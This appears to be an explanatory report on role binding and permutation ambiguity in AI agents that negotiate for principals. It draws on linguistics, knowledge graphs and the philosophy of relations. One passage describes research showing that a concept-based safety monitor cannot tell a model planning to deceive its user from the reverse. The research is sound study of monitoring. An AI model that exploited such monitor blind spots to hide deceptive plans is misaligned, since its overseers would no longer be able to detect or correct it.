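# Role binding in multi-agent and tool-using AI systems and the problem of permutation ambiguity

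## Roles, binding and the three forms of permutation ambiguity

Role binding is the record, in a mind, a text or a machine, of who does what to whom. "The buyer paid the seller" names two parties and specifies which one paid. A representation that keeps the parties and the payment but not its direction has lost the role binding, because it could equally mean that the seller paid the buyer. Linguists, psychologists and builders of neural networks have worked on this problem for decades under various names. It matters for AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that can take actions such as sending messages or placing orders. An agent acts for one party and deals with others, so it has to treat the same words differently depending on who says them. For example, it should carry out an instruction from the person it works for, but treat the same words from the other side of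 a negotiation as at most an offer.

Suppose Ana has an AI agent, D, buy a used car for her, and D negotiates with C, an AI agent that sells cars for a dealership. Ana is the *principal*, the party on whose behalf an AI agent acts. D is the *delegate*, the AI agent that acts for the principal. If D passes part of the work to a sub-agent, that sub-agent is also a delegate. C is the *counterpart* (some papers write "counterparty"), the party the delegate deals with on the principal's behalf. The dealership is C's principal, so from the dealership's perspective C is the delegate and D is the counterpart. The three terms therefore describe roles in a transaction, and the same software can have a different role in another transaction.

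A *role* is a place in a relation that an entity can occupy. The *filler* is the entity that occupies the role on a given occasion, and *binding* is the record, in a representation, of which filler occupies which role. *Distributed neural encoding of binding to thematic roles* (2021) uses the same vocabulary and writes "the cat chased the dog" as a pair of bindings, cat with a subscript for the chasing role and dog with a subscript for the chased role. Without the subscripts, "the dog chased the cat" would be written the same way. Linguists call these roles "agent" and "patient", but "agent" also names software, so *doer* and *undergoer* are safer words for the one who performs an action and the one it affects. Programmers know the same idea as slot-filler or key-value pairs, which *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (2021) lists as synonyms.

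### Six assignments, one set

Three entities can fill three roles in 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways. For the car purchase, these are:

| Principal | Delegate | Counterpart | The event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | D | C | Ana has D buy a car from C |
| Ana | C | D | Ana has C buy a car from D |
| D | Ana | C | D has Ana buy a car from C |
| D | C | Ana | D has C buy a car from Ana |
| C | Ana | D | C has Ana buy a car from D |
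| C | D | Ana | C has D buy a car from Ana |

Suppose a system stores only the parties to the deal, as the set {Ana, D, C}. A set has no order, so every row of the table gives the same set.

Vectors run into the same trouble. A neural network represents things as vectors, which are lists of numbers, and the simplest way to represent several things at once is to add their vectors up. Let Ana be (1, 0, 0), D be (0, 1, 0) and C be (0, 0, 1). The sum is (1, 1, 1) for all six rows, because addition gives the same result in any order. Longer or cleverer entity vectors do not help, since the argument never depended on which numbers they contain. Averaging fails for the same reason. Adding a further vector for "buys a car" shifts all six sums by the same amount and leaves them equal. If the six rows are equally likely beforehand, picking out the right one takes log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits of information,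 and the sum supplies none of it. (The repair known as vector binding combines each entity's vector with a vector for its role before the addition.)

Background knowledge can rule out some of the rows. If the system also has a record that Ana is a person and that D and C are programs that never commission purchases of their own, only the first two rows remain. Confusing these two can be harmful. Suppose Ana has told her delegate that she would pay up to $15,000. In the first row, that figure should stay between Ana and D. A system that settles on the second row would give it to C, the dealership's agent, as if C were entitled to it.

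The number of rows grows quickly as entities and roles are added. Four entities in four roles allow 24 assignments, and five in five roles allow 120, so a purchase that also involves a lender and an insurer can go wrong in far more ways than the one in the table.

### What "permutation ambiguity" means

Write R for a relation, such as "instructs", and R(a, b) for the fact that entity a stands in that relation to entity b. Let φ be an encoding, meaning any procedure that turns a relation and its fillers into a representation: a set, a vector, a row in a database, a state of a neural network. The encoding φ is *permutation ambiguous* for R if there are entities a and b such that

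φ(R, a, b) = φ(R, b, a)

although R(a, b) and R(b, a) are different facts. The last clause does not require the two facts to exclude each other. Ana may trust Ben while Ben trusts Ana, and these are still two facts, because either could hold without the other.

The definition extends to relations with more places. Let an assignment be a function that maps each role to its filler. Then φ is ambiguous if φ(R, σ) = φ(R, τ) for two assignments σ and τ of the same entities that describe different facts. We can also measure the degree of ambiguity by counting the assignments that fit a representation. Six assignments fit the set {Ana, D, C}, two fit a record that marks Ana as the principal and lists D and C only as "other parties", and one fits a record that labels every party with its role.

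The phrase "permutation ambiguity" has no settled definition across fields, and this report uses the one above. Engineers who separate voices in a recording use very similar terms for a different problem. Their network takes in a mixture of two speakers and outputs two tracks, and nothing determines in advance which track will hold which speaker. *Multi-talker Speech Separation with Utterance-level Permutation Invariant Training* (2017) calls this the label permutation, or ambiguity, problem. It makes training difficult because each output track has to be compared with a clean recording of the right person. A fixed convention, such as always putting the woman's voice on the first track, works in simple cases but fails once the training data contain many speakers of both sexes. A common solution is to compute the error for both possible matchings and train on the smaller one. *Probabilistic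 Permutation Invariant Training for Speech Separation* (2019) points out that the smaller error can belong to the wrong matching, especially early in training, when the network's outputs are still poor.

In the wider field of blind source separation, which aims to recover unknown signals from mixtures of them, the order of the recovered signals also cannot be determined. *Blind Source Separation Based on Sparsity* (2025) treats this as insignificant because the information lies in the shape of each waveform, not in the order of the signals. This is reasonable for audio, where a listener can play both tracks and hear who is who. But in Ana's purchase, even perfect descriptions of Ana, D and C, in no particular order, would leave open who is buying from whom.

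### Role swap, cross-pairing and slot labelling

Permutation ambiguity takes three forms, and a representation can be free of one while it suffers from another.

In a *role swap*, the form shown in the formula above, two fillers of one relation trade roles and the representation does not change. If a system stores "Ana instructs D" as the set {instructs, Ana, D}, then "D instructs Ana" produces the same set. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "The model plans to deceive the user" and "The user plans to deceive the model". Both contain the concepts model, user, plan and deceive, so a safety monitor that detects only which concepts are active inside a language model cannot tell a dangerous state from a harmless one.

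Their experiments also show why it matters which representation is ambiguous. In three language models, the narrow part of the internal state that the proposed monitor would read was close to a bag of concepts, even though the full state was not. A simple classifier recovered the roles from the full state with 97 to 99% accuracy, at least within the word pairs it had trained on. From the narrow part, its accuracy was 57 to 59%, where guessing gives 50%.

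*Cross-pairing* requires at least two instances of a relation. Suppose Ana instructs D1 and Ben instructs D2, and a system records only that Ana and Ben are principals and D1 and D2 are delegates. Every entity has its correct role, and the record would change if Ana and D1 traded roles, so this is not a role swap. But the record doesn't specify which principal instructs which delegate, so it also fits the case in which Ana instructs D2 and Ben instructs D1. As a result, D2 could spend Ana's money on Ben's car even though every role label in the record is correct.

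A set of n principals and n delegates can be paired in n! ways, which is more than 3.6 million for ten pairs. If each pair also has its own counterpart, the number is (n!)², so two simultaneous purchases leave four possibilities.

The standard example of cross-pairing comes from vision. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) describes a network with one group of features for colour and another for shape. When the input is a red apple and a green pear, the features red, green, apple and pear all become active, exactly as they would for a green apple and a red pear. Each feature is correct, but nothing links each colour to its fruit. The paper treats this as one symptom of a general *binding problem*, a network's inability to flexibly and dynamically combine information that is spread across it.

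Language models have trouble with something similar. *Slot Machines* (2026) found that large models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct regularly answered wrongly when a sentence forced them to bind two entities' information on the same word. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently.

*Slot labelling* is the ambiguity that remains when fillers sit in distinct slots but nothing fixes which slot stands for which role. Imagine a log with two columns, "party 1" and "party 2", and the entry (Ana, D). This differs from (D, Ana), so unlike a set it does register a trade of places. But one developer may have written the principal first and another the delegate first. Call their two encodings φ₁ and φ₂. Then

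φ₁(R, a, b) = φ₂(R, b, a),

and a reader who has the entry but not the convention cannot tell whether Ana instructs D or D instructs Ana. Neither encoding is ambiguous taken alone. The trouble starts when a record travels from the program that wrote it to one that follows a different convention, or none.

Some network designs deliberately use interchangeable slots, which Greff and his co-authors call instance slots. These are memory compartments that share one format and have no preferred content or order. They are good at keeping the apple's features separate from the pear's, which deals with cross-pairing. But no slot is reserved for a role such as principal, so something else has to supply the role.

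Sometimes the contents of a slot reveal its role. If one column of the log holds only human names and the other only names of software, the convention is easy to guess. *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (2026), a paper on whether separately trained networks arrive at the same internal representation, contains a mathematical counterpart. An unknown reordering of d hidden components leaves d! possibilities that cannot be told apart from the data, again six for three components. If the components have statistically distinguishable shapes, matching them across two views of the data recovers the order of one view relative to the other. The matching fails if the components are exchangeable. D and C may well be two copies of the same language model that write in the same style, in which case their roles cannot be guessed from the contents.

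### Relations that have no direction

The order of the arguments does not matter in a symmetric relation, which holds in both directions whenever it holds in one. For example, "D is in talks with C" and "C is in talks with D" state the same fact. An encoding that gives both the same representation loses no information and is not ambiguous under the definition above.

A system that stores (D, C) and (C, D) as separate entries may wrongly conclude that two negotiations are under way. *A Structural Theory of Cognitive Representation and Problem Solving* (2026) illustrates the benefit of merging orders with the task of deciding whether a sequence contains any symbol twice. Order does not affect the answer, so a system can treat all reorderings of a sequence as equivalent and use one of them, such as the sorted sequence, to represent them all. Sorting (D, C) into (C, D) likewise gives the negotiation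 a single entry.

An encoding should satisfy φ(R, σ) = φ(R, τ) exactly when σ and τ describe the same fact. The number of different representations needed therefore depends on the relation. For "Ana has D buy a car from C", all six assignments need different representations. "Ana introduces D and C to each other" is symmetric in two of its three places, so the six assignments describe only three facts. Philosophers have found such partly symmetric relations awkward to explain. Dixon (2022) recounts Kit Fine's argument that theories that give every relation fixed positions for its participants produce wrong results for relations with certain symmetries.

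The practical risk is a symmetric description of an asymmetric event. When D and C are in talks over a sale, a log that contains only "D and C in talks" records the talks accurately but omits which of them is buying.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge

Frank Rosenblatt had noticed a simple form of the binding problem in neural networks by 1961, but the classic statement of the challenge is Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), a critique of the programme of explaining thought through networks of simple connected units. They started from what they called systematicity, the fact that any native English speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. They explained this by saying that the two thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements, and argued that a network whose units have no internal structure gives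 no reason why a mind capable of one thought should be capable of the other. They also considered putting the role inside the unit, so that "John loves Mary" becomes the set {John-subject, loves, Mary-object} and "Mary loves John" becomes {Mary-subject, loves, John-object}. This prevents the role swap but not cross-pairing, because "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" has the same set of features as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". One could add separate features for being the one who loves Mary, being the one who hates Sally, and so on, but then the number of basic features approaches the number of sentences in the language. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that a network can have the required structure only by implementing a conventional symbol system. Many researchers have since disputed that conclusion, and what produces systematicity in neural networks is still being tested. *A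 Bounded Evaluation Protocol for Representational Systematicity* (2026) tests role-filler binding against a rival explanation, in which the structure is spread over the geometry of a network's internal states and need not be in any one vector tied to a role.

### The working parts of a language model

D and C both run on language models, which are networks that continue a text by predicting what comes next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a series of steps called layers.

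A language model takes in and produces text as a sequence of *tokens*, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of a word. "Ana instructs D" is a few tokens long, and the model has to infer from their order and context who instructs whom.

*Attention* is the operation that lets a model use information from other tokens when it processes a given token. In most language models, only earlier tokens are available. The model computes a weight for each available token and combines their information in proportion to those weights. When it processes "D", it can therefore use the fact that "Ana instructs" came just before.

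The *residual stream* is the vector that a transformer keeps for each token and updates at every layer. If a model has bound D to the role of delegate, these vectors should encode that binding.

One of the two main ways researchers look for role information in a model is to train a *probe*. This is a simple classifier that reads a property, such as "this entity is the doer", from the model's internal activations, which are the intermediate numbers the network computes. An accurate probe shows that the information is there, but not that the model uses it.

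An *intervention* is an experiment that changes a model's internal activations to see whether its behaviour depends on them. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023), for example, replacing one entity's activation with another's made the model behave as if the text had named the second entity.

A *chat message* is a piece of text with a *source role*, a label the chat system attaches to show where the text came from. The label can be system (standing instructions, usually from whoever runs the service), user, assistant (the model's own earlier output) or tool. Source roles do not correspond exactly to principal, delegate and counterpart. An offer from C could reach D under the label "user" in one system and "tool" in another, and neither label identifies C as the seller's side.

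A *tool call* is structured output, typically a function name and a list of arguments, that the surrounding software carries out as an action. When D pays for the car, the call might name a transfer function with one argument for the payer and one for the payee. If D swaps the two names, the call is still well formed, but it lists Ana's account as the payee.

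## Argument order, named roles and event records

An *ordered predicate* is a simple way to record that Ana instructs her delegate D. It consists of a relation's name followed by its fillers in a fixed order, as in instructs(Ana, D). Reversing the names gives a different expression, instructs(D, Ana), so the order prevents the role swap. The notation also prevents cross-pairing as long as each fact keeps its own brackets, because instructs(Ana, D1) and instructs(Ben, D2) allow only one pairing.

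The expression still doesn't mark the first place as the instructor's, so the reader has to know the convention from elsewhere. English word order suggests the right reading for "instructs", but it gives little help with delegation(Ana, D). Philosophers also dispute whether an ordered position can specify a role at all.

Even people who define such conventions make mistakes with them. *A Survey of Link Prediction in N-ary Knowledge Graphs* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2025) describes a notation in which each position stands for a fixed role. In one example, about Einstein's Nobel Prize, the relation is called "awarded_with_time_place", but the entries after the prize are Switzerland and then 1921, so the place comes before the time. A reader can correct this easily because 1921 is obviously not a place. If D and C are swapped, the reader can't detect the error from the contents.

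An ordered predicate also has a fixed number of places. Suppose Ana adds a deadline and the record becomes instructs(Ana, D, Friday). In logic, this is a new three-place relation that doesn't imply the old two-place one. Wellwood (2026), in *Events and Argument Structure*, illustrates the problem with "Jones buttered the toast in the kitchen". This implies that Jones buttered the toast, but no rule of logic leads from a three-place "butter" to a two-place one. A special rule could connect each such pair of predicates, but each new kind of detail would need more rules.

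### Named roles

The record {instructor: Ana, instructed: D} pairs each filler with a named role, so the pairs can come in any order and a deadline can be added as another pair. Tool calls commonly carry their arguments in JSON objects, which work the same way.

Named roles still require writer and reader to agree on what the names mean. Suppose D's log contains {client: Ana, agent: D}. If the dealership's software uses "client" for anyone who buys a car and "agent" for its own sales staff, it will misread this well-formed record.

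Linguists who label the roles in large collections of text have had to choose a vocabulary of role names. One option is a short list of general *thematic roles*, such as doer, undergoer and instrument, that applies to every verb. VerbNet, a classification of English verbs, has 20 of them. Palmer, Gildea and Kingsbury (2005) decided against this option in *The Proposition Bank* because a universal set is so hard to define. In a purchase, for example, the buyer and the seller both act voluntarily, and each gives something up and receives something, so "doer" fits them both. The linguist David Dowty proposed treating doer and undergoer as clusters of properties that a participant can have more or fewer of. The *Semantic Role Labeling Tutorial* (2013) lists properties of the undergoer such as changing state or being affected by another participant. Counting each participant's properties gives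 a ranking, but the counts can be close.

The Proposition Bank, or PropBank, uses numbers instead and defines them separately for each verb. Arg0 is generally the typical doer and Arg1 the typical undergoer. The numbers from Arg2 upwards have no consistent meaning across verbs. Arg2 is the instrument for "kick", the source for "accept" and the distance moved for "edge".

FrameNet, a parallel project, starts from types of situation, which it calls frames, and names the participants in each. Its commerce frame has a Buyer, a Seller, Goods and a Payment. Palmer and colleagues compare the two schemes on a pair of sentences about one event, "Chuck bought a car from Jerry for $1000" and "Jerry sold a car to Chuck for $1000":

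| Participant | PropBank, "bought" | PropBank, "sold" | FrameNet, both sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chuck | Arg0 | Arg2 | Buyer |
| Jerry | Arg2 | Arg0 | Seller |
| The car | Arg1 | Arg1 | Goods |
| $1000 | Arg3 | Arg3 | Payment |

A PropBank record that has lost its verb has a slot-labelling problem, since in a sale Arg0 could be the buyer or the seller. FrameNet's labels stay the same when the verb changes from "buy" to "sell", but unlike PropBank's, they don't record which party the sentence presents as the doer.

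Delegation is hard to represent in both schemes. In "D bought a car from C for Ana", PropBank's roles for "buy" make D the Arg0, C the Arg2 and Ana the Arg4, the party who benefits. But Ana would also be Arg4 if a friend had bought her the car as a surprise, so the label doesn't show that she commissioned the purchase. FrameNet's Buyer role is ambiguous here. Palmer and colleagues gloss it as the receiver of the goods, which fits Ana, but the grammar of the sentence suggests D. Two developers using "Buyer" could reasonably assign it to different parties.

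PropBank has labels for some cases in which one party makes another act. In "Mr. Dinkins would march his staff out of board meetings", the staff are the Arg0 of "march", and Mr. Dinkins gets a special label, ArgA, which is used with only a small set of verbs. With "force", "persuade" and similar verbs, the party under pressure has a role in each of two actions. If a ruling forces a company to slash its earnings, the company is the Arg1 of "force" and the Arg0 of "slash". D also has two roles, receiving Ana's instruction and making the purchase. Palmer and colleagues reverse the two numbers in the sentence that explains this double role, but their labelled examples are correct.

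Building the vocabulary takes the most work. PropBank needed over 4,500 sets of roles, and a typical set took 10 to 15 minutes to write, or roughly 750 to 1,100 hours in total. Once the definitions existed, people applied them consistently. Two annotators labelled everything independently, and their agreement on the numbered roles was 0.96, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. In about 0.6% of all annotations, one chose Arg0 and the other Arg1. Reading roles off sentence position would have taken less work but been much less accurate, because the grammatical subject was the Arg0 in only 79% of cases, not counting passive sentences.

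PropBank's maintainers have since restored general roles alongside the numbered ones. *PropBank Comes of Age* (Pradhan, Bonn and colleagues, 2022) explains that every numbered role now also carries a tag such as "proto-agent" (the typical doer), "proto-patient" (the typical undergoer) or "goal", and that many entries link to their equivalents in FrameNet and VerbNet.

### Event records

In 1967 the philosopher Donald Davidson proposed that a sentence about an action also refers, implicitly, to an event. In this style, Ana's instruction becomes

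instructing(e1), by(e1, Ana), to(e1, D),

where e1 is an *event token*, a label for this particular act of instructing. A deadline is one more statement, until(e1, Friday), and deleting it leaves a record that is still true. This solves Wellwood's problem with the toast.

Davidson's own version was closer to instructs(e1, Ana, D), which still put the participants in ordered places. According to Ludwig, Hector-Neri Castañeda suggested in a comment that the doer and the undergoer should each have a separate relation to the event. Terence Parsons developed this suggestion into the format above in 1990. The format allows further inferences. For example, by(e1, Ana) alone implies that Ana did something.

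The event token is what settles cross-pairing. Take the earlier case in which Ana instructs D1 and Ben instructs D2. Without event tokens, a separate statement for each participant's role leaves the pairing open:

instructing, by(Ana), by(Ben), to(D1), to(D2).

With event tokens, the record becomes

instructing(e1), by(e1, Ana), to(e1, D1),
instructing(e2), by(e2, Ben), to(e2, D2).

A program can now shuffle the six statements or spread them over several tables, and anyone can restore the pairing by collecting the statements that share a token. The brackets of an ordered predicate also show which arguments belong together, but only while the fact is not split up.

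Event tokens also distinguish repeated events. If Ana instructs D on Monday and again on Tuesday, a set of facts contains instructs(Ana, D) only once. Davidson (2001) treats an event as a dated particular that doesn't recur, so each instruction gets its own token. If Ana then cancels Monday's instruction, Tuesday's remains in force.

All this requires one token per event. Wellwood discusses sentences like "the boys carried the mannikins upstairs", in which the mannikins relate to the carryings as a group and no particular pairing of boys with mannikins is implied. Likewise, if a log uses one token for a whole batch of instructions, with Ana and Ben as instructors and D1 and D2 as recipients, cross-pairing returns because the log doesn't record who instructed whom.

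Role swaps are easy to catch in most event records. In by(e1, Ana), the first place holds an event and the second a party, so by(Ana, e1) is visibly malformed. When both places hold events, however, a swapped record is still well formed but means something different. Let e2 be D's purchase of the car from C. Then prompted(e1, e2) means that Ana's instruction led to the purchase, whereas prompted(e2, e1) means that the purchase came first and led Ana to give the instruction, perhaps to approve it after the fact. Establishing whether D had permission at the time requires telling the two apart. The names "by", "to" and "prompted" also need agreed meanings, so event records have the same vocabulary problem as named roles.

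Abstract Meaning Representation, a notation for the meaning of sentences, combines PropBank's roles with event tokens. For the sentence "We will order him a pre-op ECG", Pradhan and colleagues show a record with separate tokens for the order, the ECG and the operation. The man has a single token, which fills one role in the order and another in the operation. A record of Ana's purchase could likewise use one token for D, both as the party instructed and as the buyer.

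### Facts with three or more parties

A *knowledge graph* is a database that stores facts as triples of two entities and a relation, such as (Ana, instructs, D). "Ana has D buy a car from C" involves three parties, not counting the car, so it doesn't fit into one triple. Wei and colleagues report that facts with more than two entities make up 45.9% of one standard test collection and 11.6% of another.

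A fact with three parties, such as Ana buying from C through her delegate D, can be stored whole in three formats. The position-based format is an ordered predicate, has_buy_from(Ana, D, C). The role-based format is a set of named pairs, {principal: Ana, delegate: D, counterpart: C}. The third format is a main triple with qualifiers, ((D, buys_from, C), {principal: Ana}). It suits facts with an obvious subject and object, but someone has to choose the two main parties, and here that choice makes Ana a qualifier even though the purchase is hers. The position-based format requires no such choice, but as *Link Prediction with Relational Hypergraphs* (2024) notes, its data contain no role names.

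Researchers test these formats by hiding one entity in a fact and having a program rank candidates for the hidden entity. The score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right answer. In the comparison by Wei and colleagues, the best program on the first of the two collections used a main triple with qualifiers and scored 0.668, while the best position-based program scored 0.528. The programs also differ in their neural networks, so the difference in scores doesn't show that the qualifier format is better.

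Many systems instead split a fact with several participants into pairs. *HyperRAG* (Lien, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) argues that no such split can preserve all the information unless it adds something like an event token. In the paper's example, Alice gives Bob a book and Carol a pen. The split records that Alice gave to Bob, gave to Carol, gave a book and gave a pen. It would record the same pairs if Bob had received the pen and Carol the book, a problem called cross-pairing.

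The example is weaker than the claim, because one more kind of pair, linking each receiver to an item, would repair it. But storing every pair doesn't always work either. Suppose there have been three purchases:

- Ana had D1 buy from C2.
- Ana had D2 buy from C1.
- Ben had D1 buy from C1.

The resulting record contains the pairs Ana–D1, D1–C1 and Ana–C1, each from a different purchase. It would contain the same pairs if D1 had also bought a car from C1 for Ana. An auditor therefore can't tell from the record whether that fourth purchase took place, and could charge Ana for a car she never ordered.

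A counting argument proves the general claim. With m entities that can each fill any role, a three-place relation has m³ possible facts, and so 2^(m³) possible databases. A split into k kinds of pair has km² possible pairs, and so 2^(km²) possible databases. When m is larger than k, there are more original databases than split ones, so at least two originals must have the same split. With ten kinds of pair, eleven entities are enough to guarantee this.

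Adding an event token to the graph removes the problem. The purchase becomes a node, e1, with one labelled link each to Ana, D and C. *Knowledge Hypergraphs* (2019) says this conversion, called reification, loses no information. But Wei and colleagues and *Link Prediction on N-ary Relational Data Based on Relatedness Evaluation* (2021) say that splitting facts into triples using extra entities can lose structure. For roles, *Knowledge Hypergraphs* is right, since the three links at e1 are enough to rebuild the original fact.

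The stronger objection is practical, since *Knowledge Hypergraphs* also reports that existing prediction methods perform unsatisfactorily on the converted data. Retrieval takes more steps as well. Lien and colleagues calculate that a search that specifies k of a fact's n parties needs up to n − k further lookups for each match, whereas a format that keeps the fact whole needs one read. A search that specifies only Ana therefore takes two lookups instead of one read, a small increase that is worth accepting to know who bought from whom. In their question-answering system, replacing whole facts with pairs lowered the average ranking score from 36.45% to 34.15%.

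### The formats compared

"Whole" in the table means that all the parties to a fact stay together in one record.

| Format | Role swap | Cross-pairing | Slot labelling | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set of parties: {Ana, D} | Possible | Prevented while the fact stays whole | No slots to label | Loses all role information |
| Ordered predicate: instructs(Ana, D) | Prevented | Prevented while the fact stays whole | Possible unless writer and reader share the order | Fixed number of places |
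| Numbered roles: buy, {Arg0: D, Arg2: C} | Prevented | Prevented while the fact stays whole | Possible if the verb or its list of roles is missing | A list of roles for every sense of every verb |
| Named roles: {instructor: Ana, instructed: D} | Prevented | Prevented while the fact stays whole | Prevented if both sides define the names alike | Shared vocabulary |
| Main triple with qualifiers: ((D, buys_from, C), {principal: Ana}) | Prevented | Prevented while the fact stays whole | Main triple needs a shared order, qualifiers need shared names | Someone must choose the main pair |
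| Pairs without an event token: instructs(Ana, D), buys_from(D, C) | Prevented | Possible | Possible unless writer and reader share the order | Can't always rebuild the original facts |
| Event record: instructing(e1), by(e1, Ana), to(e1, D) | Prevented, but order matters between two events | Prevented if each event has its own token | Prevented if both sides define the names alike | Shared vocabulary, more statements and more lookups |

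## Does an ordered position say which role an entity holds?

In instructs(Ana, D), the order of the names prevents a role swap, but a reader still needs a convention to know that the first name is the instructor's. The relation itself could supply this convention if instructing has a direction, from the instructor to the instructed, that the notation can copy. Bertrand Russell argued in 1903 that relations do have directions. Philosophers have since raised serious objections to his view, but the alternatives have problems too. One of the best known can't account for the relation among three people sitting in a circle.

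### Instructing and being instructed

*Directionalism* is Russell's view that a relation applies to its participants in an order. He wrote that a relation between two terms "proceeds, so to speak, from one to the other", and he thought nobody could define this direction in simpler terms. When Ana instructs D, the relation proceeds from Ana to D.

A relation with a direction should also have a *converse*, which runs the opposite way. The converse of "instructs" is "is instructed by". Russell held, as Dixon explains in *How to Be a Postmodal Directionalist*, that these are two relations, while a symmetric relation such as "is next to" is its own converse. His reason was partly linguistic. *Quo Vadis, Metaphysics of Relations?* (2022) quotes his remark that "greater" and "less" each have a meaning even when nobody mentions the things they relate, and that the two meanings are certainly different.

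Now suppose D's log contains both instructs(Ana, D) and is_instructed_by(D, Ana). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relations* (2016) sets out three principles that seem plausible separately but can't all be true. Applied to the log, they are:

1. *Converses:* "instructs" and "is instructed by" are different relations.
2. *Identity:* Ana's instructing D is the same fact as D's being instructed by Ana.
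3. *Uniqueness:* no fact arises from more than one relation.

If the log describes one fact, and each fact can come from only one relation, then "instructs" and "is instructed by" must be the same relation after all. Kit Fine used this conflict against Russell in *Neutral Relations* (2000) and concluded that relations have neither directions nor converses.

Uniqueness is probably the weakest of the three. Fine defends it by arguing that when two relations produce the same fact, the only plausible explanation is that a single relation without direction underlies both. He compares relations to roads, which have no direction even though people speak of "the road from Princeton to Trenton". Dixon replies that the air link between Glasgow and Barra consists of flights that each go one way, and he sees no reason to think that relations are more like roads than like flights.

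Dixon also adapts an argument by Andrew Bacon into a counterexample to Uniqueness. In the car purchase, holding C fixed in "Ana has D buy a car from C" leaves a two-place relation between Ana and D, "has someone buy a car from C". Holding Ana fixed instead leaves a different two-place relation, between D and C. Both relations yield the same fact, so Uniqueness is false as stated. But Dixon grants that Fine could restrict it to relations that can't be defined in terms of others, which would bring back the conflict.

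A directionalist can also give up Identity and accept two facts that can't exist without each other. Dixon thinks this is tolerable in metaphysics. It would be a nuisance in D's log, because a program that counts facts would count Ana's one instruction twice.

A different problem, about meaning, goes back to Williamson's *Converse relations* (1985). One reader of instructs(Ana, D) could take the word to stand for instructing and start from the first name, while another could take it to stand for being instructed and start from the second. Both would count the record as true exactly when Ana instructs D, so nothing in their use of the word shows which relation it stands for. Donnelly (2021), in *Explaining the differential application of non-symmetric relations*, describes the worry as circular, because we need the convention about order to settle which relation the word stands for, and we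 need to know the relation to settle the convention. Williamson concluded that a relation and its converse are the same relation.

The second reader does no harm because the two differences cancel out. But a third reader who makes only one of the changes will conclude that D instructs Ana. This is slot labelling, and it can happen even if Russell was right about directions, because a relation's direction doesn't help a reader who can't tell how the notation maps onto it.

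### Places without an order

*Positionalism* keeps the idea that a relation has places for its participants but denies that any place comes first. On this view, a fact consists of the relation and an assignment of entities to its places. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy labels a relation's two places % and #. If Ana occupies % and D occupies # when Ana instructs D, then D occupies % and Ana occupies # when D instructs Ana, so the two facts are distinct.

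Converses are no longer a problem. "Is instructed by" would have the same two places as "instructs", with the same occupants, and was supposed to differ only in direction, which positionalists don't recognise. The two entries in D's log are two ways of writing down one assignment.

Symmetric relations are harder. Ana's being next to Ben is surely the same fact as Ben's being next to Ana, but if "is next to" has two places, Ana and Ben can fill them in two ways, which makes two facts. *Plural Slot Theory* (2018) concedes that Fine's criticism applies fully to the strict version of positionalism, in which each slot holds at most one entity. The usual reply gives "is next to" a single place that both neighbours occupy, so swapping them changes nothing. The same idea works for "Zoe sits between Ana and Ben", with one place for the person in the middle and another that the two people at the ends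 share.

An entity's place in an ordered list doesn't determine its role when the arrangement is circular. Donnelly's example is three people standing clockwise in a circle. If Ana, Ben and Zoe sit clockwise around a table, and we ignore which chair each one has, their names can be listed in six orders, but there are only two seatings. Ana–Ben–Zoe, Ben–Zoe–Ana and Zoe–Ana–Ben all describe one seating, and the other three orders describe its mirror image.

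If Ana and Ben shared a place in this relation, trading chairs would leave the assignment unchanged even though it reverses the circle, so two different seatings would count as one. The same is true of any other two of the three people, so each needs a separate place. But separate places allow six assignments for only two seatings, because moving everyone one chair to the left changes the assignment without changing the seating.

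The n participants in any relation can be listed in n! orders. Let s be the number of rearrangements that keep the fact the same, including the one that moves nobody. Each fact then accounts for s of the orders, so there are n!/s distinct facts.

| Relation | Orders (n!) | Rearrangements that keep the fact (s) | Facts (n!/s) | Places that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana instructs D | 2 | 1 | 2 | Two |
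| Ana is next to Ben | 2 | 2 | 1 | One, shared by both |
| Zoe sits between Ana and Ben | 6 | 2 | 3 | One for the middle, one shared by the ends |
| Ana, Ben and Zoe sit clockwise in a circle | 6 | 3 | 2 | None |
| Ana has D buy a car from C | 6 | 1 | 6 | Three |

Donnelly's general rule is that places fit a relation only when we can build every rearrangement that keeps the fact the same from two-party swaps that also keep it the same. The circle has only rotations and no such swaps, so places don't fit it.

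Like circles, a tug-of-war of two against two is an exception. Teammates can trade places and the teams can trade sides, so eight of the 24 possible orderings of four people describe the same contest, which leaves 24/8 = 3 distinct facts. Giving each team one place yields six assignments, because swapping sides counts as a new contest. "These two are in talks with those two" has the same structure, so records of negotiations can have this problem.

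To solve this, Francesco Orilia proposes breaking the difficult relations into simpler ones. The seating could become three statements: Ben is next clockwise after Ana, Zoe after Ben, and Ana after Zoe. Rotating the names returns the same three statements, and reversing the circle gives three different ones. This works well for the circle, but positionalists need an analysis for every difficult relation, and under Orilia's approach they have to find them case by case.

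Donnelly objects that the circle is a problem for directionalists as well, because if each order is a different way for the relation to apply, they should also end up with six seatings. Dixon answers that a relation can apply in several orders at once. "Is next to" runs both ways between two neighbours, and sitting clockwise would run through Ana, Ben and Zoe in three orders. This gives two seatings, but only because the theory specifies which orders go together, which direction alone doesn't determine.

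### Fine's comparison between facts

Fine's alternative, *antipositionalism*, uses neither directions nor places. On his view, the fact that Ana instructs D differs from the fact that D instructs Ana only in how each is connected to other facts about instructing. If we start with the fact that Ben instructs D2 and simultaneously substitute Ana for Ben and D for D2, we get the fact that Ana instructs D. To get the fact that D instructs Ana, we have to substitute D for Ben and Ana for D2.

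This handles the circle. Suppose Kim, Lee and Max sit clockwise at another table. We can substitute Ana, Ben and Zoe for them in six ways. Three of these produce one seating and three produce its mirror image, so we get two distinct facts without having to say what place anyone occupies.

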